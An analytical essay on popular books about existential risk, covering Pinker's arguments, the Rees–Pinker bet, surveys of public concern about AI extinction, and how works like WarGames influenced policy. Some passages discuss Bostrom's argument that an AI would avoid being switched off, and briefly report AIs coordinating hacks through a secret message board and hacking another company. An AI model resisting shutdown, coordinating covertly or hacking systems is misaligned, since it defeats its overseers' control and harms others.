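Pinker thought that estimates of doom tend to grow because disasters are easy to invent. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, so each new scenario makes disaster seem more likely. Someone might put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% when asked for a single overall estimate, then give ten separate dangers 1% each and arrive at almost 10%, without having learned anything new. Commentators also have an incentive to be gloomy, because the public sees pessimists as serious and optimists as naive.

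Pinker's main example was the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they would read the year as 1900. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker noted that many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no trouble either. This is better evidence that the danger was exaggerated than the lack of failures alone, though some of those who did nothing may have been using software that its makers had already fixed.

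Writers can also fail to imagine a danger. Jonathan Schell's long account of nuclear war missed the possibility that smoke might block out the sun. A list of dangers may therefore leave out something that does happen, even if it includes many things that never will.

Pinker argued that few people want to commit mass murder and that most of those who do could not manage it. Complicated plots tend to fail because of mistakes, informers and police surveillance. But his argument was sound only for the technology of the past. Suppose that 8,000 people, or one in a million, would like to kill as much of humanity as they can. If one in a thousand of them could make a suitable virus, that leaves eight people, and if 99% of such attempts fail, the expected number of successes is 0.08. If technology improves until one in ten could make the virus, as Rees feared, the expected number rises to eight.

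Pinker also called the present a uniquely safe time because people can now track asteroids and may one day cool a supervolcano. Toby Ord, however, puts the existential risk from all natural dangers combined at much less than one in a thousand per century. Even perfect protection against them would offset only a tiny part of the risk he attributes to new technology.

### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

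Pinker thought that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the chapter, compares their reasoning to worrying that jet planes will start carrying off cattle because they have outflown eagles. Evolution gave humans both intelligence and a drive to beat their rivals, but an engineered machine need not have that drive. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his remark that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

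This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but not to Nick Bostrom's earlier argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) recalls explaining this theory at an event shortly before the book came out, after which Pinker raised an objection it had already addressed. Haggstrom calls the chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship".

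Pinker discussed an AI that causes harm by following its instructions too literally, such as one that turns everything into paper clips. He thought the scenario was self-refuting, since a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would surely understand what its makers had meant. He wrote that understanding what people want from an instruction is part of intelligence.

Language models have since borne out part of this, because they are usually good at working out what a user means. But Pinker himself had written a few pages earlier that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If that is right, a very intelligent machine could understand perfectly what its makers want and still pursue something else.

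He was more persuasive about how fast AI could improve. He argued that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world, which takes time however fast a computer thinks. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam's point that an AI with a design for a better chip would still need a factory, energy and materials from many countries. These limits make an overnight leap to superintelligence less likely, but Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on one.

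Several of the chapter's statements about AI now look wrong. Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, although OpenAI and DeepMind were already working towards it. He also wrote that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. By August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, OpenAI had disclosed that rogue AIs used a secret message board to coordinate hacks, and Meta had reported that one of its AIs hacked another company. These incidents make it harder to rely on Pinker's assurance that engineers test their systems before giving them power, though they don't prove that AI will wipe anybody out.

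Pinker acknowledged that someone might imagine a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off. He advised, "Don't build one", which Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend.

Other readers were much kinder to the book as a whole. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote that Pinker was possibly the person on earth "most qualified" to tackle such large questions. But Émile Torres attacked the book in Salon and urged readers to search it for errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed", in a passage quoted by Why Evolution Is True (2019). Torres had reasonable complaints about the chapter, but an error is not evidence of intent to deceive. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker wrote that irate attacks on the book from both the right and the left had taken people aback.

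### What eighty safe years can show

Pinker expected pessimists to answer that a man who falls off a roof can also say "so far so good" as he passes each floor. The serious argument behind the joke is that a graph of life expectancy shows how ordinary years have gone, and it can rise steadily until a once-in-a-century disaster. The bank that Ridley chaired, for example, had good results until the year it collapsed.

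About eighty years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war between great powers. If the risk is the same every year, it is easy to calculate how likely so long a safe period would be:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 safe years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it is quite compatible with 1%, which would make a war more likely than not over the next century. It does give optimists some support, since someone who began by thinking 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now give the higher figure a probability of about 33%. But it would take several centuries to tell two such small risks apart with any confidence.

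Human extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. If 1,000 planets had a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 had a 0.1% risk, about 450 of the first group and 920 of the second would still have inhabitants after eighty years. All of those inhabitants would see a perfect safety record. Some philosophers conclude that the inhabitants can learn nothing from this record, since they were bound to see it on either kind of planet. Others reply that two-thirds of the surviving planets are of the safer kind, so the inhabitants should think they are probably on one of those. John Leslie's doomsday argument has prompted a similar disagreement.

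It matters only for disasters that leave no witnesses. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave billions to write about it, so the fact that none has happened is evidence, though weak.

Pinker accepted that wars and pandemics have "thick tails", meaning that extreme cases are rare but not astronomically rare. He argued that there are too few extreme cases to calculate the odds, so any figure mostly reflects how confident its author feels. This is a fair criticism of Ord's table, but it also weakens Pinker's own claim that some of the risks are minuscule, because he has no better data than Ord.

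Scoring predictions made in advance is a fairer test than remembering the worst ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares specialists in particular dangers with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events. The 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. On those questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical specialist had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical superforecaster had put it at 1%. The short-term results give little reason to prefer either figure.

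### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 Pinker put money on part of his argument by accepting a bet that Martin Rees had offered in 2002. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, gives the terms. Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident as harmful as an attack. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment, so Rees could win with fewer than a million deaths. The loser would pay $400 to charity.

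Past biological attacks and accidents supported Pinker's side. In 1984 a cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and none of them died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and an earlier leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66. But Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would have the means to do far worse.

Then COVID-19 killed well over a million people before the deadline. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. In the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off settling the bet.

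In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explains that he and Rees had set no rules for deciding the cause of such an event because neither had expected it to be so unclear. They eventually adopted a question that a user called Tamay had posted on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Ridley, a friend of both, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of eleven named health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

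The rule was clear but a poor test of what had happened. The list included China's own health agency, which was unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. No two agencies made the statement, so Metaculus resolved the question as "No" in January 2025, and Pinker won under the agreed terms.

Later that month the CIA said it now thought a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in this view and no new intelligence. The CIA was not among the eleven agencies, so its view would not have helped Rees even if it had come a month earlier.

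By December 2024 Pinker, who had won, thought he had probably been wrong. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had come to favor a leak. Ridley, who would have taken Pinker's side in 2017, believed that Rees had really won.

Forecasters with good records leaned the other way. The panel in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024) put the chance of a natural origin at 74% and of a research accident at 25%. Scott Alexander bet that new evidence would not turn superforecasters towards the leak theory within two years, and in August 2026 he announced that he had won $250,000.

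Most virologists also favour an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes studies in which the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market rather than the laboratory. In June 2025 an expert panel of the World Health Organization found that the weight of the evidence pointed to animals. In a later *Nature* article, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of its members said that most peer-reviewed studies pointed to animals too. But the panel had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak, and it said the question remained unresolved. An animal origin looks more likely, which would mean that Pinker deserved to win.

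Even so, his win is weak evidence that Rees worried too much. If the chance of such an event had been 4% a year, there would still have been a 48% chance that none would happen in the eighteen years after Rees offered the bet.

### Hannah Ritchie and the optimists about AI

Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World* (2024) is about environmental problems, though its title sounds like a reply to Ord. Ritchie, a data scientist at the website Our World in Data, covers air pollution, climate change, deforestation, food, the loss of species, plastic in the oceans and overfishing. She argues that people alive now could be the first to meet everyone's needs without leaving the environment worse for their descendants. Solar power, for instance, became about 90% cheaper in a decade.

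Like Pinker, she thinks that despair discourages people from acting, and she felt hopeless about the environment herself as a student. She does not say that the problems will solve themselves or that humanity is safe from engineered diseases or AI. Her book does not contradict *The Precipice*, since Ord also attributed only a small part of the total risk to climate change.

The best-known recent optimist book about AI is *Superagency* (2025), by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, and the writer Greg Beato. They want companies to release AI to the public in stages and correct its faults as people find them. Their argument resembles Simon's about adaptation and has the same limit, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Hoffman's investments also gave him a financial interest in the conclusion. The book came out eight months before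 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it responds only to earlier warnings. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, also rejects talk of extinction, though not out of optimism. They regard such talk as hype that distracts people from the harm AI companies already do.

Optimism has probably sold better than warnings, though there are few figures to compare. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling showed how badly most people underestimate the world's progress. The book sold more than a million copies, at least ten times the total Scott Alexander gave for *What We Owe the Future*. Gates helped distribute *Factfulness* by offering it as a free e-book to everyone who graduated from an American college in 2018. But Rosling also listed five global risks to worry about, including a pandemic and a world war.

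Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* was a New York Times bestseller, as MacAskill's book and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later were. Gates, who had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three years earlier, called Pinker's book "my new favorite book of all time". His one complaint was that Pinker dismissed the danger from robots too quickly.

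## Whether the public noticed: surveys from 2022 to 2026

In April 2022, four months before *What We Owe the Future* came out, 19% of Americans in a large survey said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% seemed to know what it was once researchers had checked their answers. Neither figure rose in later surveys, so the campaign for William MacAskill's book doesn't seem to have made his movement or his philosophy widely known. But by summer 2026 about a third of the Americans in a small survey named AI, without prompting, as a likely cause of human extinction, up from 7% in late 2022. Books probably account for only a small part of that rise.

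### Who had really heard of effective altruism

The 2.6% figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, a survey of 6,130 adults. People often say they have heard of things they haven't. Most do so by honest mistake, because a phrase sounds familiar and they would rather not look ignorant. The mistake is easy to make with "effective altruism" because both words are ordinary.

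The researchers first showed people a list that mixed effective altruism with 19 unrelated terms and asked them to tick the ones they knew. They did not describe it as a philosophy or a movement, which would have made its meaning easier to guess. People who ticked it then had to explain it in their own words. By a permissive standard, 6.7% of adults gave an explanation that probably showed they knew the term. A stricter standard required more detail, such as mentioning the use of evidence to do as much good as possible with donations or a career. Many people had worked out a decent definition from the two words alone, and some of them admitted it.

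Another check is to include decoys, which are terms or names the researchers made up. Anyone who claims to recognise one is guessing, confused or not paying attention, so the share who do gives a rough idea of how many people falsely claim to recognise the real items. In 2022 the researchers put the decoys last, to avoid making people suspicious earlier, and excluded the roughly 5% who picked one.

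The first list also included "gastronomic realism", a real but very obscure philosophical term. Only 2.8% of the whole sample ticked it, but 10.4% of those who passed the stringent test did. Rethink Priorities suspected that some people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it, so even 2.6% is probably too high.

The researchers repeated the survey after the book launch and the collapse of FTX. The 2024 figures are from *Pulse 2024*, and Rethink Priorities published the 2025 ones.

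| Survey | Claimed to know effective altruism | Passed the permissive test | Passed the stringent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

This doesn't show that Americans forgot about effective altruism, because the researchers had planned to add more checks after 2022, which would lower the later figures. But there is no sign of the increase one would expect if the campaign had reached a mass audience. In late 2023 another pollster reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, but that poll had no checks, and 19% had already claimed to know the term before the launch. FTX made less difference to the public than many effective altruists feared. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*,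 about 99% of the people who knew of the movement did not mention the company.

The result for "longtermism" was even weaker. In early 2025, 5% of about 5,600 adults claimed to have heard of it, while 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented. Guessing alone could easily produce a figure as low as 5%. But "longtermism" looks stranger than the invented phrase and may attract fewer false claims, so some of the 5% may have been telling the truth.

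In the 2025 survey, about 1–2% of Americans recognised MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, roughly the same as for a made-up name. Before his book launch, 2.1% had recognised MacAskill. In 2025, 12% claimed to know of the podcaster Sam Harris, 18% of Sam Altman and 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ruined FTX and whom MacAskill had brought into effective altruism.

### Why a national survey would miss the readers

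Even if Americans had bought all of the 100,000 or so copies of *What We Owe the Future*, the buyers would be only about 0.04% of the country's 260 million adults. A sample of 6,130 people would include two or three of them.

Two surveys of 6,000 people each can reliably detect a rise from 2.6% only if it is larger than about 0.6 percentage points, or 1.5 million adults. To detect a rise of 0.04 points, each survey would have needed more than a million respondents. Every buyer of the book could have learned from it what effective altruism was and explained it to several friends without visibly changing the results.

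If the articles and interviews around the book had taught even 2% of adults what effective altruism was, and those people had remembered it, the later surveys would very probably have detected it. The surveys are good evidence against a lasting effect on the general public, but they provide little evidence about smaller groups, because a book could persuade a thousand officials and professors without changing the results of a national poll. Awareness was already much higher among educated people. In 2022, 11.7% of those with a graduate degree passed the permissive test, compared with 3.7% of those whose education had ended with high school.

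### Naming AI without a prompt

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risk, has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question does not mention AI. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology" alone.

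About 300 people took part in each survey. With samples this small, the results would vary even if nobody changed their mind. For two surveys with shares p and q, the margin of error for the change is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/300 + q(1 − q)/300). For the rise from 15% to 24%, the margin is 6.3 percentage points. If opinion had not changed, a difference larger than the margin would occur only about one time in twenty.

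| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The two latest rises are clearly larger than sampling error. The first rise is borderline, and the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The 27-point increase over the whole period is far too large to be sampling error.

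These margins are valid only for a random sample, but the participants had signed up to take surveys on Prolific, a survey website. The Observatory admits that some did not take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend across years is more reliable than any single year's figure, provided that similar people signed up each year.

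The level does look too high for the country as a whole. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in summer 2024, weighted the answers to match the population, and found that 9% named AI. Climate change came first at 58%, then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. When YouGov instead showed people a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Some people evidently find extinction by AI plausible once they see it on a list, but either don't think of it themselves or are embarrassed to write it down.

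In August 2025, 16% of 1,128 American adults picked AI from a list when they could choose up to three causes, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without a list, although one would expect people to choose AI from a list more often than they name it unprompted. Opinion may have changed in between, and the questions differed, but the Observatory's participants were probably also more aware of AI than most Americans. YouGov's respondents chose AI far more often than a zombie apocalypse (3%) or an alien invasion (2%), but far less often than nuclear war (55%).

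Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's results pointed out another problem, which is that someone may know the argument about AI well and still think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory calls its measure awareness, but part of the rise could come from people who heard the argument years ago and only recently started to believe it.

### ChatGPT, rogue AI and the books

*What We Owe the Future* came out before the Existential Risk Observatory's first survey, so the series can't measure its effect. The obvious explanation for the first rise is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By April 2023 at least 80% of participants had heard of it, and the Observatory suggested that news coverage of it had caused the rise.

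*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a better candidate, since it appeared in September 2025, between the surveys that found 15% and 24%. But in the twenty months between those surveys, AI also improved enormously and millions of people watched the *AI 2027* video. If the nine-point rise held for the whole country, it would amount to more than 20 million adults, while the book probably sold about ten thousand copies in its first week. The interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares may have had more effect than the book itself. Without a survey just before publication and another soon afterwards, nobody can tell how much effect either had.

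The rise from 24% to 34% came in 2026, after most of the book's publicity. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI caused it. *The AI Doc* also opened in cinemas that spring, but its audience was far too small to explain the rise.

News coverage can change people's answers for a few minutes. In April 2023 the Observatory divided 350 people into seven groups of 50 and gave each group a different article or video about the danger from AI. Afterwards, 48% of those who had read Yudkowsky's article in *Time* gave AI a more prominent place among their extinction risks. The figure was 52% for *The Economist*, a difference of two people, and about 30% for two Fox News items. There was no comparison group, and anyone who has just read about AI is likely to mention it.

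A more careful survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no general increase in pessimism. It used a panel recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers on a website. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July, a fall well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect a change in opinion. However, Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and its interviews ended on 19 July, which may have been too early to capture the full effect of the summer's news.

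### What people mean by "concerned"

National polls give very different figures for how many Americans fear extinction by AI, largely because they ask different questions. In a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams had reported a figure of 63% in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But when pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

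Some of the gap may reflect events over the summer, but people can also be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone might reasonably tell Quinnipiac they are very concerned and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction isn't likely. Concern depends on both how probable a disaster seems and how bad it would be, so it is a poor measure of whether anyone has accepted Yudkowsky's forecast or Toby Ord's.

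Repeating the same question avoids some of this trouble. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before YouGov recorded a rise during 2025. The fall is evidence against the view that the warnings of those years steadily won people over. People may have become less concerned because they had grown used to ChatGPT and nothing terrible had happened.

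The recovery has been uneven, creating a political divide that barely existed in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Concern about AI has also not made it a priority for voters. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. 25% of all voters thought that AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two, and this group made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or they may not quite believe the alarming answer they give pollsters. Similarly, filmgoers' concern about climate change rose more than their willingness to join a campaign after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*.

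The public's main fear also differs from the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asked to choose, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. The 30% is a lot of people, but a pause for safety checks is much milder than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, which could last for decades.

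### The weakest messages

Supporters of longtermism chose some of their terms with the public in mind, and at least one seems to have been a mistake. The researchers who had tracked awareness of effective altruism also ran several pilot studies in which they showed about 2,100 American adults a set of the movement's terms, descriptions of the ideas, or both. Longtermism was the least popular in all three versions, while people liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well.

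Bad wording can't be the whole explanation, since longtermism did poorly even when people saw only the description, which used MacAskill's mild definition of the long-term future as *a* key moral priority. In a further study of about 1,200 British adults, longtermism scored 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for global catastrophic risk reduction and 6.00 for AI safety. A score of 4.75 is above the midpoint, so on average people didn't object to longtermism, but they preferred the practical work that longtermists recommend to the philosophy behind it.

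Warnings about extinction also do badly when people compare them with other worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

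This method shows only which messages people prefer, not whether a message works. A warning about extinction could move many people and still lose every comparison with one about their children. Three messages are a small sample of what a writer could say about extinction, and one badly chosen message lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Still, the result fits what other pollsters find when they ask about everyday concerns. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults are increasingly worried about jobs.

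Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They say they have not tested either explanation for AI. They also point out that people who already work on AI safety are a poor guide to the public, because warnings of extinction moved them to act.

Their Google search data show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between August 2021 and September 2025. The highest peak came in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. A smaller peak followed in August 2025, but it coincided with a far larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, after news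 reports about the death of a 16-year-old. The data end in the month that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so they can't show whether the book led people to search for the topic.

Who gives a warning also matters. The research firm Engagious (2026) told people they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which matches the political divide in YouGov's figures. But the same people supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

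## Whether officials and other influential people acted on these works

Politicians have often quoted popular works about catastrophe, and a few have changed policy soon after reading or watching one. The two clearest examples involve fiction. The film *WarGames* (1983) prompted Ronald Reagan to ask whether someone could break into the military's computers, and the novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) helped persuade Bill Clinton to stockpile drugs against a biological attack. Officials have also taken notice of Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but there is no good evidence that their books changed any government decision.

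### How to judge a claim of influence

An official quoting a work is weak evidence that the official acted on it, because a speechwriter can add a quotation to a speech that defends an existing policy. A request for the author's advice is stronger evidence, though officials may have wanted an expert and not read the book. A law or directive whose text follows the work is better still, especially if it contains something that nobody else was proposing. The best evidence would show that officials would not have made the decision without the work, which usually requires knowing what they were already planning and what they said in private.

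| Work | Officials quoted or discussed it | Officials consulted its author | Policy text follows it | Decision depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Yes | No sign | No | Unlikely |
| *WarGames* | Yes | No sign | Partly | Probably, for the first inquiry |
| *The Cobra Event* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably, for one meeting |
| *The Precipice* | Yes | Yes | Partly | No evidence |
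| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Yes | Partly | No evidence |

### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan's diary does not show that *The Day After* turned him towards arms control, though the film's admirers often credit it with doing so. He watched a tape at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called the film "powerfully done" and said it had depressed him. His conclusion matched his existing policy, that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

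In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, Reagan called *The Day After* "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why his policies should continue. George Shultz made much the same case on ABC two nights later.

The film might still have changed Reagan's mind more slowly. Overpeck notes that in his memoirs Reagan connected it with his belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. But Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has said it is a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in this.

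Reagan had other worries in the same weeks. In his diary entry of 18 November, he called a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war "a most sobering experience". The military had spent two years preparing it at his request, so the film did not prompt it. He also thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to reassure them, and he and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts to open channels to Moscow. The film may have deepened his dread, but he went ahead with the new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

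### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David the weekend it opened in June 1983. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that a few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?", and that Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

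Vessey had given President Reagan's question about the film to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham answered it and, according to Kaplan (2016), then became the main author of a directive on computer security that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

Government documents make the connection look less direct. According to a routing note attached to the CIA's copy of a draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a working group first met on 29 August 1983, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw *WarGames*. The group was to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on telecommunications, and the NSA had a draft ready for the first meeting. Neither the note nor the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984),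 mentions the film.

But the main change in the draft was to extend a communications policy to cover computers, which Reagan had asked about. The CIA officer who wrote the note thought this significantly changed the policy's scope. The directive also gives a good reason for the change that had nothing to do with Hollywood, which is that the old distinction between computers and telecommunications was disappearing.

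GAO, the congressional auditor, found in its testimony *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended. The same subcommittee had opened a hearing in September 1983 by showing a clip from *WarGames*, so the similarity may not show that Washington was heading the same way without the film.

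Specialists had worried about computer security since the 1960s, and one of them, the engineer Willis Ware, had advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*. President Reagan heard this old warning through the film and had the power to demand an answer from his officials. He probably would not have asked in the summer of 1983 without it, though the growth of computer networks would surely have forced the government to adopt some computer security policy later.

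Reagan's directive put the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks objected and soon got Congress to pass a law overriding that part of the directive. The directive addressed spies and intruders, not the film's more frightening idea that a machine might start a nuclear war by itself.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

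Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* is about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. According to *Germs*, Crowley's review of a book about biological weapons, a molecular biologist at a private gathering in 1997 urged Clinton to read the novel. The novel badly frightened him, and he began recommending it to other people.

The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, wrote that President Clinton met scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" Richard Preston's novel The Cobra Event. The meeting impressed him so much that he asked the scientists to brief senior defence and health officials. Preston testified to a Senate hearing on biological weapons the same month. In October Clinton signed a budget that included about $51 million to stockpile drugs and vaccines for civilians, and his speed surprised some officials. The United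 States still has the stockpile, and the agency that runs it ordered 500 million masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Clinton himself gave Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* a smaller part. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad of the New York Times* (Clinton, 1999), he first mentioned real attacks, including the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City and the release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. He then mentioned the enormous Soviet weapons programme, and only after that the novel, which had impressed him because Preston's stated sources seemed "fairly credible". He said that his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had teased him that day for having raised the subject six years earlier. The novel had been out for only fifteen months, so by this account his interest predated it.

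Fear of biological terrorism had also been growing independently of Preston. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) traces it to officials, legislators, scientists and journalists throughout the 1990s. In March 1996, Senate investigators said an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was only a matter of time. The novel probably explains why the April 1998 meeting happened, and perhaps why the stockpile followed so quickly. Clinton later requested $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological attacks (Russo, *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*), about 27 times the first stockpile budget, and the novel explains much less of that request.

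Some critics thought a thriller was a terrible basis for policy. A columnist in MIT Technology Review complained that "merchants of fear" had goaded the administration into spending money on an imaginary danger while tuberculosis and malaria killed people every day. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) also linked the government's alarm to the president's reading. The historical record supported the critics. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only five cases in which terrorists had used or tried to use them. Only one of the five harmed anyone, and nobody died.

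That record could not rule out the worse attack with better technology that Martin Rees feared, though a novel could not show that such an attack was likely. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, reportedly advised Preston to replace anthrax with a less plausible engineered virus. Lederberg also warned officials about bioterrorism in person. If Clinton heard the same warning from both men, it may have reflected a single opinion.

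### Ord as a speaker's source and as an adviser

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021 (Johnson 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). He said that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has been around for 200,000. He compared the million years to an eighty-year life, in which humanity would be sixteen and, in Ord's words, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

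Johnson built the whole speech around the comparison, so he or his speechwriter had taken more from Ord than a single line. But the speech was about climate change, which Ord rates as a hundredth as dangerous as AI. Johnson wanted commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees" before the climate summit Britain was about to host in Glasgow, and he mentioned AI only as a way to produce more food. The £11.6 billion in climate aid that he boasted about dated from 2019, before *The Precipice* came out, so the book could not have prompted it.

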